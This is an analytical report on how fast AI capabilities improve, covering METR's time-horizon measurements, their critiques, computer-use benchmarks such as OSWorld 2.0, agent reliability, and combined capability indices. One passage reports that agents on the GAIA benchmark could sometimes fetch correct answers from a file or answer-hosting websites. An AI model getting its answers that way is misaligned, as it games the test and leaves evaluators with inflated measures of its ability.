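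Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours and in none at tasks of two to four hours. The fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The post's guess is that, for safety reasons, Anthropic avoided training the model to hack. In a small suite, the tasks in a range of lengths may all come from one field. A model that is weak in that field then seems stuck at that range, and its successor seems to leap ahead once the developer starts training for it. Neither the stall nor the leap is good evidence about software ability in general.

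One of METR's authors replied to the post and put the limited number and distribution of tasks near the top of his list of reasons for caution. Another commenter answered that the exponential trend rests on six years of results, not 14 tasks. This is a good argument for the long-run slope, but not for any claim about what happened in 2025.

The tasks also differ from real work in ways unrelated to their field. Kwa and colleagues list five, which Witkin quotes. A program scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended answers and value judgments. No task involves other agents to cooperate or compete with. Few tasks require the model to use a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalise a single mistake. The environment also usually changes only when the model acts, whereas an office changes regardless of what one worker does.

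In METR's *Time horizon limitations*, Thomas Kwa adds that every task is self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. He therefore thinks there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that a model can do three years of work with regular feedback from a manager, or without a manager, and no task in the suite could distinguish the two.

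### The same models on different tasks

In January 2026 METR added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and revised 53 others, bringing the total to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which made the change a rough natural experiment.

Older models had shorter time horizons on the new suite, and newer ones had longer horizons. The horizon for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not rerun the models from before 2023 and used their old horizons in both calculations.

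The experiment is not clean, because METR also replaced the software that runs the tests and estimated the two trends from somewhat different sets of models. But it published horizons for three models under every combination of tasks and software, in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, old software | New tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6 | 6.0 | 5 |
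| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 56 | 59 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 116 | 78 | 119 |

With the old software, the horizon doubled about 3.4 times between GPT-4o and o3 on the old tasks and 4.3 times on the new ones. With the new software, it doubled 3.7 times on the old tasks and 4.6 times on the new ones. So changing the tasks added nearly one doubling to the measured progress between the two models, and changing the software added about a third of one. The confidence intervals for all these horizons are wide, and this is only one pair of models, but the result fits METR's view that the tasks mattered more.

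METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for choosing them. They all came from HCAST, so they did not add any missing field. If adding more tasks of the same sort can shorten the estimated recent doubling time by a fifth, adding tasks from law or management might well change it more. The direction of that change is not obvious, since the new tasks made progress look faster.

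After the update, *METR Time Horizons* reported that horizons were growing tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The old tasks already showed much of that acceleration, and the rest came from the new tasks and software, though some readers took the update as news about the models. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. If horizons double every 89 days, a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress.

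### Why work goes missing

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark developers' preference for work that they can describe in a short instruction and check easily. Ease of checking probably matters most for how fast capabilities improve, because it affects training as well as testing. Model developers make extensive use of reinforcement learning, which rewards results that a program can verify. As Kwa notes, any task that a program can grade can also become a training exercise. Gradable tasks that do not overstate models' abilities at all would have to be more realistic than the model developers' own exercises, which is hard to achieve.

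This is a reason to expect faster progress on the included tasks than on other work, unless the training methods carry over easily, as Rein suggested they might.

Human times are another constraint, because people have to do each task first to set them. METR paid people $50 to $100 an hour for the HCAST tasks, plus bonuses. At those rates, before bonuses, one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $400 to $800, and one attempt at a month-long task of 167 hours would cost $8,350 to $16,700. Each task needs a few attempts, some of which fail, so the total is several times higher. Kwa says that his team did the least work needed for a robust enough result, because building and timing the tasks was so expensive. Cost also helps explain why the tasks allow for mistakes, since more of the paid attempts would fail if a single slip ruined them.

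The suite has to be run again for every new model. At eight attempts per task, 228 tasks make 1,824 attempts. If a person spent 15 minutes judging each one, a single model would take 456 hours, or more than eleven working weeks. Tasks that need a live colleague or customer would take even more of people's time. This keeps work with other people out of the suite regardless of how well models do it, so we can infer little from its absence about how fast they are improving at it.

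According to Kwa, most benchmark developers share METR's preference for tasks that models may be able to do within one to two years. Unlike cost or grading, this criterion depends directly on how soon developers expect models to succeed.

### Witkin's critique

Witkin thinks METR's graph is beyond repair. He objects to the unrealistic tasks, but he considers the times recorded for humans a worse problem. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, so slow workers earned more, and only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on short tasks, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

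A uniform error in the human times would not change the doubling time, as the earlier reanalysis of METR's data showed. Witkin answers that the error is not uniform. Experts might save little time on short tasks but a great deal on long ones. If so, the long tasks are shorter than METR thinks, and the true trend is flatter.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose experts are no faster than METR's recruits on one-minute tasks but five times faster on eight-hour tasks, with the advantage growing steadily in between. In expert time, the range from one minute to eight hours then covers 6.6 doublings instead of 8.9, and a doubling time of 89 days becomes 120 days. If experts are 18 times faster on the eight-hour tasks, it becomes 167 days. Both multipliers come from METR's own code, where it found that maintainers were five to 18 times faster than outsiders. They are probably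 too high for the suite, whose tasks are meant to need little background knowledge.

METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared, but Kwa's note addresses many of the same points. He agrees that top engineers would be faster than the people METR timed. He argues that errors growing with task length would hardly affect the doubling time, because the lengths span a factor of about 10,000. Over that range, a fivefold error at the long end would lengthen the doubling time by about a fifth. Kwa also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

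Witkin also objects that models may have seen some of the answers. About a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 groups of tasks that METR used, and 21 of those had either public solutions or public task descriptions. Leaked answers would make models look better than they are, but they would exaggerate the rate of improvement only if newer models benefited more than older ones. Newer models may have benefited more, but Witkin does not test this.

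Witkin's conclusion that the graph supports no meaningful inference goes further than his evidence. The calculation above roughly doubles the recent doubling time at worst, and the horizons still grow exponentially. Kwa's claim is also narrower than the ones Witkin attacks. Kwa stands by the results as an estimate of how fast models improve on software and research tasks, and accepts that many people draw conclusions from them that the evidence does not fully support. Witkin has no more data than METR does on work outside the suite. He points out that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, but that success rate doesn't show how fast models are improving on them.

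### Absence is not slowness

None of these audits measures how fast models improve at the missing work. Law supplies only 0.3% of the examples that Wang and colleagues counted, but that is still nearly 60 tasks, and METR tracks progress with 228 tasks. Running those legal tasks on every new model for a few years might show a usable trend, which could be as steep as the one in software. Wang and colleagues say that better programming could speed up other kinds of work, because people do so much of it with software.

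Some scores are missing because a test has become too easy for the strongest models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on the broad exam MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. The strongest models already scored near the top of both, and developers had moved on to harder tests. The paper adds that developers may also omit a benchmark because of its cost or because the result does not suit their marketing.

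The error in a measured rate of progress is (1 − w)(r₁ − r₂), where w is the share of work that the suite represents, r₁ is the rate of progress on that work, and r₂ is the rate on all other work. An audit helps to estimate w, but estimating r₂ requires running successive models on the other work.

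## Trends compared across domains

In July 2025, METR made the first systematic attempt to estimate how fast models were improving outside its own suite. Running several years of models on new tasks would have been slow and expensive, so METR used scores that others had already published. The resulting study, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, compares rates of improvement as well as levels. Its main conclusion, which METR still repeats on its chart's page more than a year later, is that other domains have similar exponential trends at different levels.

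Nobody had published those scores with time horizons in mind, so METR had to make assumptions about the missing information. One of those assumptions directly affects the estimated rates.

### Horizons from published scores

The researchers chose nine benchmarks for which they could estimate how long the tasks take humans and on which many of the best models had public scores. These included GPQA Diamond (science questions), MATH and a mock version of the AIME exam (contest mathematics), LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles), OSWorld (operating a desktop computer), and WebArena (operating websites).

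The human times are much rougher than those for METR's own suite. For MATH, Thomas Kwa built a small app and timed himself on 28 problems, getting 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used his times on similar puzzles from when he was preparing for job interviews, about 8 minutes for an easy one, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. For the AIME, he divided the three hours of the exam among its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. For OSWorld, METR took the lengths of recorded demonstrations and increased them because people had completed only 72.36% of the tasks.

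METR then used nearly the same formula as before, with an allowance for lucky guesses:

p(success) = c + (1 − c) · σ( β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) )

The new term c is the chance of guessing correctly. It is one in four for a question with four options and one in a thousand for an AIME question, because an AIME answer is always a whole number from 0 to 999.

Each model has two unknowns, the horizon h and the steepness β. Researchers can estimate both when a benchmark's published results include separate scores for easy and hard tasks. Many benchmarks' results include only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. In those cases METR assumed that β was 0.6, the average on its own suite, and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. At that value of β, each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

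The assumed slope, β, matters because the same gain in log-odds means more doublings when β is low. If the true slope in some domain is 1.2, assuming 0.6 can give twice as many doublings as really happened and so halve the estimated doubling time. If the true slope is 0.3, the same assumption would make the domain appear to improve half as fast as it really does.

METR had enough data to check the shortcut of assuming a slope of 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, and found that the true slope was much steeper, so the shortcut exaggerated the growth in horizons. The shortcut was more accurate on METR's own suite, where the horizons were always within a factor of two of the original estimates and usually within 25%.

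### What METR excluded

A time horizon means little if longer tasks are not harder. METR therefore excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if β, which measures how strongly success depends on task length, was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. Below that value, doubling a task's length changes the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

Success on Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, depended only weakly on video length. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the decline continued at that pace, the model would reach 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any in the benchmark. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding the relationship, METR ran GPT-4o mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video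 bears on the question. It again found no clear link between length and success. One reason may be that a question can depend on the same few moments however long the video is.

METR also dropped some individual results on GPQA Diamond, because the strongest models did nearly as well on the questions that take experts longest as on the quick ones. These exclusions don't seem to have made the models look better, since they were doing well on both benchmarks. But the method leaves out any domain where difficulty has little to do with how long tasks take people, whether models are improving in it quickly or slowly.

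### Similar rates, with one exception

In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on the mock AIME were among the fastest-growing, doubling about every three months. METR's own suite was in the middle of the group, with a doubling time of about four months, so its pace did not seem peculiar to the tasks METR had chosen.

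Computer use, the example given for the theory of constant gaps, had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those in the other domains. Its horizons were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

Growth rates described as "similar" can still differ widely. A domain that doubles every two months doubles six times in a year, while one that doubles every six months doubles twice, so the first gains on the second by a factor of 16. METR's results show that software is not the only domain with fast exponential growth, but they leave room for large differences in speed among the domains it studied.

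Self-driving was the clear exception. METR estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's system doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. It used drivers' reports, collected on a website, of how far the car goes before they have to take over, and converted these distances into times by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. If a takeover is equally likely at every moment and the average time between takeovers is k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half when t equals k · ln 2. An average of 100 minutes between takeovers therefore gives a 50% horizon of about 69 minutes.

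The Tesla figure is weak evidence about language models. Tesla's system is not a language model, and owners may switch it on only where they trust it. METR also thought that Waymo, a competitor, was probably far ahead, but Waymo did not publish the necessary data. Still, the Tesla trend is the slowest in the study and the only one based on real-world use rather than a benchmark. With a single case, we can't tell whether the slow improvement is due to driving, Tesla, or the difference between benchmarks and real use.

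METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field, partly because developers can train on such tasks. It did not know how big the difference was, or whether it was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of improvement. METR also warned that people may create benchmarks for domains where progress is likely in the following months, which would leave only the faster domains to observe. Its study can't correct for this, since it could include only domains with a benchmark on which models had been tested repeatedly. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that are mostly missing from the study's nine benchmarks.

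The study is therefore good evidence that fast progress extends beyond software, but not that slow domains are rare, because slow domains were the least likely to be in the sample.

### Computer use since 2025

Computer use was the only area in METR's study where language models were far behind, and METR could not say whether such areas would catch up or stagnate. The best available test is how models have performed at computer use since then.

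Models have improved a great deal on the original OSWorld tasks, which take a person a median of about two minutes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) reports scores of 57.6% for GPT-5 and 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version, compared with 72.36% for people on the original.

That last figure comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), where XLANG Lab and its collaborators argue that such scores overstate real progress because the tasks are short and narrow. Their replacement benchmark, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the model has to follow a PDF tutorial, use an old reimbursement portal, find the right amount in messy receipts and trace the order through email and bank records. A new email changes the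 task partway through, and the model can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another program.

Opus 4.8 had the best result but completed only 20.6% of these tasks. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%. Both figures count a task only if every part of it is correct. With credit for partial completion, Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%.

METR's formula would predict much of the fall from 83.5% to 20.6% from task length alone, so the fall is weaker evidence than it seems that the old benchmark concealed a weakness. The new tasks are about 48 times as long, or 5.6 doublings, and the log-odds of success are about 3.0 lower on the new benchmark. That gives a slope of about 0.53 per doubling, close to the 0.6 that METR had assumed for computer use but could not check. METR had suggested that two benchmarks in one domain could be used to estimate a rough slope, but warned that they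 may differ in more than length. These two do, because XLANG Lab built the new tasks around things that agents find hard.

With that slope, Opus 4.8 has a 50% horizon of about 17 minutes on computer use, and GPT-5 about three minutes. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the horizon doubled about two and a half times in at most ten months, or roughly once every four months. That is close to METR's doubling time of 131 days for software since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for that figure. Four months is longer than the 89 days METR found for software since 2024, but the estimate for computer use is too rough to establish a difference.

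The gap in level between software and computer use has hardly closed. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, was 12 hours on software tasks, about 40 times the 17 minutes for computer use. The estimate's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours puts the factor anywhere from 18 to 240. On these rough figures, computer use has remained well behind software but improved at about the same rate, so a suite that leaves it out would overstate the level of progress but not the rate.

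These estimates are rough. They treat every task in a benchmark as if it took the median time, combine two models from different developers running on different software, and use two versions of the older benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* also reports that agents often failed at tasks people found easy, which is evidence against relying so heavily on human time.

### Faulty scores and changing tools

A benchmark's errors matter more as scores approach the maximum. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models judged every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed all the cases where the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. The paper concluded that 15.3% of the attempts had been wrongly marked as failures. Of the 57 attempts from OSWorld-Verified, ten (17.5%)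 were wrongly marked, eight because the checking program rejected a valid solution and two because the task was broken. One of the broken tasks was to report the battery level on a virtual machine that had no battery.

If the agents in that sample failed about half of all OSWorld tasks, faulty verdicts would affect around 9% of the benchmark, more than half of the 16.5% that Opus 4.8 still fails. Its successors could then improve considerably while gaining few points, so progress would appear to slow. The audit covers only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how many recorded successes were also wrong.

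Trends on the longer benchmark are hard to measure because the tools around the model are changing. In the main tests for *OSWorld 2.0*, agents generally worked through the screen, by clicking and typing. *LongHorizon-Harness*, published in August 2026, describes a system that can also run text commands on the same machine to inspect files and execute scripts, which may well be a better way to do the work. If scores rise after such a change, the rise reflects both better models and an easier way to do the tasks, so it doesn't show how fast the models are improving. The existing scores show how well models handle hour-long computer use, but measuring their rate of improvement would require running successive models in the same way.

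The reasons agents fail offer some indirect evidence about their visual skills. In 2024, the original *OSWorld* paper found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than three-quarters of the 550 failures it examined. The agents often had a sensible plan but clicked in the wrong place. By 2026, according to *OSWorld 2.0*, basic control of the screen was no longer the main problem. Agents forgot constraints, missed information that arrived partway through a task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. Dong and colleagues also found that agents failed more often at planning and checking than at clicking.

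Models' ability to locate things on a screen and act on them, which had seemed slow to improve, improved enough within two years that it was no longer the main obstacle in computer use. This fits the idea that low performance in 2024 was a poor guide to later progress. However, it doesn't measure how fast visual perception improves in general, and the harder tasks would have exposed planning failures even without this progress.

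### Does reliability improve more slowly?

Consistency may also be slow to improve, but unlike the other candidates, it spans domains. A model that completes a task on one attempt may fail it on the next, and most benchmarks would not show this.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They also reworded the instructions, introduced technical faults and asked the models how confident they were. They then calculated an overall reliability score, meant to be separate from accuracy. Accuracy climbed steadily over the two years, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

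The newest models followed the same pattern. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports a noticeable jump in accuracy with models released after January 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But on GAIA, those two models were no more reliable than their predecessors.

This is the best evidence so far of something that improves more slowly than benchmark scores suggest. How much weight it can bear depends on what the score measures. For each task, the consistency of outcomes is

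(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds in all five runs gets 1. So does a model that fails in all five. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04.

A very weak model looks consistent because it almost always fails. In Princeton University's table, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, one with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55, and one with 79.0% scores 0.87. A series of models that progressed from the first result to the last would gain only 0.07 in consistency, even though it had gone from failing consistently to succeeding fairly consistently. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separate reliability from accuracy, and acknowledge that this could be done in other ways. The share of tasks that a model completes every time is more useful for judging how soon someone could leave a task to it.

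Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report both single-run and repeated success on OSWorld. GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of single runs and completed 45.4% of tasks in all three of its runs. Sonnet 4.6 scored 70.2% and 61.2%. Sonnet's odds of success were 1.7 times GPT-5's for a single run and 1.9 times GPT-5's for three successes out of three. By this measure, reliability improved at least as much as single-run accuracy, but two models from different developers are not enough to establish a trend. Requiring success in more runs also still lowers the completion rate sharply. Over ten runs, GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once but only about 36% every time.

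Unclear task instructions also cause some of the inconsistency. When researchers rewrote the instructions to state the success criteria explicitly, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The model had been following different reasonable readings of the original instructions, and the grader accepted only some of them.

METR found that the 80% time horizon doubles about as fast as the 50% horizon, but these horizons don't measure how consistently a model performs on a given task. A model can reach an 80% success rate by always completing four-fifths of the tasks and never the rest, or by having an 80% chance of completing each one. Its result on any given task is unpredictable only in the second case.

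The parts of the Princeton score have also improved by different amounts. Models have become much better at estimating how often they will be right overall, but not clearly better at telling which GAIA tasks they got wrong. Resistance to technical faults was already near its maximum, so it could add little to any trend. A single reliability score hides these differences, much as an average over domains hides differences between domains.

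The evidence is also limited because the team used one scaffold for each benchmark. When the team audited the GAIA set-up, it found that agents could sometimes get the correct answers from a file or from websites that host copies of them. It has since blocked that access and corrected an error in the consistency formula. After these corrections, the results still showed that reliability lags, but they come from two benchmarks, one of which has only 26 usable tasks.

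### Weaknesses without a rate

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews the areas where people still have an advantage: long projects, unfamiliar problems, awareness of one's own errors, learning from little data and physical action. For many of these, it can give only a level of performance, not a trend. Robots, for instance, succeed at 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index. That figure depends on much besides language models.

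Some weaknesses that have been measured repeatedly have disappeared quickly. When GPQA appeared in late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had reached 87.7%. Margondai and colleagues observe that when models overtake experts, the rise from well below expert level to expert level or higher usually takes one to two years.

The one-to-two-year figure covers only domains in which models overtook experts. A domain where they had closed only a fifth of the gap in four years would be left out. The figure is therefore good evidence that a weakness can vanish quickly, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

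Models appear to be growing more aware of their errors, though the tests differ too much for anyone to calculate a rate of improvement. Margondai and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models claimed 80 to 100% confidence regardless of their accuracy, and early results on Humanity's Last Exam in which the gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 70 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues found that the stated confidence of recent models, especially Claude models, matched their success rates much better.

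### Which benchmarks stay useful

Benchmarks that have not yet saturated might reveal which domains improve slowly. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides data to test that idea. It examines 60 text-only benchmarks, most of them widely used by developers, and records properties such as age, size, language and answer format.

They measured saturation by comparing the five best models on each benchmark. Let s₁ be the best score and s₅ the fifth best. The index is

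S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

and SE is the statistical uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. When the difference is small compared with the uncertainty, S is close to 1. The researchers counted values of 0.7 or more as high. By that standard 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, and 14 of these had values of at least 0.9.

In an analysis of all the properties together, a benchmark's age and its number of test questions were the two most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, though that difference on its own was not statistically significant. Benchmarks that experts had written or selected tended to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

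Several popular safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended questions saturated about as often as those with multiple-choice questions. Keeping the test questions secret did not seem to help either, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to be sure.

The effect of size follows partly from the formula. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best scores 86%. With 400 questions, the index is about 0.86 and the benchmark counts as saturated. With 10,000 questions and the same scores, the index falls to 0.47 and the benchmark no longer counts as saturated. This is reasonable, because a larger test distinguishes similar models better, but it means that a benchmark can stay unsaturated because it has many questions, even if its subject is no harder for the models.

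The study's result for languages shows how such comparisons can mislead. Benchmarks that include several languages had lower saturation rates than English-only ones, but the researchers attribute most of the difference to the multilingual benchmarks being younger, at 33 months on average compared with 49. The lower rates therefore may not mean that models improve more slowly in other languages. Multilingual benchmarks also don't necessarily include languages with little written material, where one would most expect models to lag.

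Saturation can occur at a low score. If the five best models all score about 20%, the saturation index can be as high as if they all score 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the first case stagnation, but note that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. Saturation also doesn't show how quickly models improved. A benchmark may fail to separate the current models because they all improved quickly or because none improved.

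### The rates side by side

The table lists the measured rates of improvement alongside the areas where researchers have only a level of performance or a direction of change. The computer-use rate is the rough estimate calculated above.

| Domain | Measure | Rate | Period or date | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and research tasks | Time horizon on METR's suite | Doubles every 131 days since 2023, or 89 days since 2024 | To January 2026 | Fairly good: results for each task and many timed human attempts, but few long tasks |
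| Contest mathematics | Time horizon on a mock AIME | Doubles about every 3 months | To mid-2025 | Moderate: results for each question, but human times estimated from the exam's length |
| Science questions and programming puzzles | Time horizons on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench | Double every 2 to 6 months | To mid-2025 | Moderate to weak: rough human times, and length stops predicting difficulty for strong models on GPQA |
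| Computer use, short tasks | Time horizon estimated from OSWorld scores | Doubles roughly every 4 months | August 2025 to June 2026 | Weak: two models, different software, and a slope from two unlike benchmarks |
| Computer use, long tasks | Full completion on OSWorld 2.0 | Unknown; the best model completes 20.6% | June 2026 | A level only |
| Self-driving | Time between takeovers in Tesla cars | Doubles about every 20 months | To mid-2025 | Weak: drivers' reports from one company, and not a language model |
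| Video questions | Accuracy by length of video | No meaningful time horizon | To mid-2025 | A level only |
| Reliability | Princeton's combined score | Moderate gains on τ-bench, almost none on GAIA | Early 2024 to mid-2026 | Moderate: 15 models, but two benchmarks and a consistency measure that rewards steady failure |
| Completing a task every time | Three successes out of three on OSWorld | 45.4% for GPT-5 and 61.2% for Sonnet 4.6 | Published April 2026 | Weak as a trend: two models from different developers |
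| Household robotics | Success at real household tasks | Unknown; robots succeed at 12% | 2026 | A level only, and not a test of language models alone |

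## Whether capabilities rise together: evidence from combined indices

Few domains have a measured rate of improvement, and several of those rates are rough. These gaps would matter less if one underlying ability drove all of a model's scores, because any broad set of benchmarks would then track that ability, and the missing domains would improve along with the rest. Capability indices depend on this premise. Epoch AI's index is the best documented, and its formula shows how a single score can hide slow improvement in one domain.

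### How the index combines benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, predict every benchmark score from one equation:

score(m, b) = σ( α_b · (C_m − D_b) )

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula, C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. The slope α_b sets how quickly scores on benchmark b rise with capability.

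The team fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. If two models were never scored on the same benchmark, the fit compares them through other models and benchmarks that link them.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set both by giving WinoGrande, an early test of commonsense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Epoch's published index uses the same method with different units.

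Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model, but they assumed one for simplicity, and it works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual results is 0.81. When they refitted their statistical model to 100 random selections of benchmarks, the median rate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as before, so the trend doesn't depend on a few benchmarks. But every selection came from the same pool, which they think leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

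### Why the index can't show a slow domain

Suppose that models' capability in some domain grows at half the general speed, so that a model with general capability C has only C/2 there. For a benchmark in that domain with slope α and difficulty D, the formula gives

σ( α · (C/2 − D) ) = σ( (α/2) · (C − 2D) )

The right-hand side describes an ordinary-domain benchmark with half the slope and twice the difficulty. It gives every model the same score as the slow-domain benchmark. Each benchmark's slope and difficulty are free parameters, so the fit will match the slow domain's scores perfectly and leave the capability trend unchanged.

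An invented benchmark shows the effect with the real capability estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 1.60 | 2.65 |
| Capability in the slow domain | 0.80 | 1.325 |
| Score on a slow-domain benchmark (slope 4, difficulty 1) | 31% | 79% |
| Score on an ordinary benchmark (slope 2, difficulty 2) | 31% | 79% |

The fit also hides a constant gap. If models improve at the normal speed in a domain but always trail by g units, the benchmark looks like one that is g units more difficult. In general, a lower level raises the fitted difficulty, and a lower rate reduces the fitted slope and usually changes the difficulty as well.

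A benchmark can have a low slope because models improve slowly in its domain, or because it mixes very easy and very hard questions, so models pick up points gradually. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. To tell which low slopes reflect slow domains, we need a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models' own scores, such as the time people take to do the tasks.

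A change in relative speed is easier to detect. If a domain kept pace until 2025 and then stalled, no single slope would fit all its scores, and newer models would do worse there than predicted. But detecting this takes many scores spread over several years, which neglected domains rarely have. If nearly all the scores on a benchmark are close to zero, the fit can hardly determine its slope or difficulty. Ho and colleagues suspect they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

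A benchmark with a low slope also has less influence on the estimated capability. In a least-squares fit, that influence depends on the square of how much the predicted score changes with capability, so at the same score, a benchmark with half the slope has a quarter of the influence. If fast and slow domains begin to diverge, the index will therefore tend to follow the fast ones.

### Reported and unreported benchmarks

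Ho and colleagues compared two kinds of benchmark to find out whether developers were tuning their models to the benchmarks whose scores they publish. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had publicly reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. They compared the nine reported benchmarks from that period with the ten unreported benchmarks that had results for the most models.

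The researchers estimated every model's capability separately from each group, adding one shared benchmark to both so that the scales matched, and repeated this with different shared benchmarks. Estimates from the reported group were 0.12 units higher on average, which is equivalent to two to three months of progress. They then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a gap chance would produce. The p-values, which give the share of random divisions with a gap at least as large, ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the gap was not statistically significant.

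This is a weak null result. If the random gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the real gap would have had to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to five months of progress, to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The repeated comparisons all use the same 19 benchmarks, so they provide little independent evidence.

The test is weaker still because it can detect tuning to the reported benchmarks mainly when some models have received more of it than others. If developers had tuned all their models equally, those benchmarks would look easier, and the index's fit would assign them lower difficulties.

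The comparison has two more shortcomings as evidence about missing domains. It measures a gap in level, averaged over models, and doesn't test whether capability grows faster on the reported benchmarks. The unreported benchmarks are also still published tests with standard scores. Those on the team's list include video games, story writing, computer-aided design and making software run faster, so a small gap between them and the reported benchmarks provides very little evidence about management or legal work.

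### One factor or several

The more direct test for a single ability is to examine how scores on different benchmarks vary together. Factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis, reduce a table of models' scores to a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences between models. If one quantity accounts for nearly all of the differences, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others.

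The methods differ in how they treat variation that is peculiar to one benchmark. Factor analysis estimates it separately, whereas principal component analysis treats it as shared, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not strictly comparable, but recent studies all find one dominant quantity:

- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examines 19 models on five benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and general knowledge. The first component explains 90% of the variation, compared with the 40 to 60% usually attributed to general intelligence in people.
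- In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component explains 79.4%.
- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten benchmarks, and finds a single factor that explains 75%.
- In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70%.

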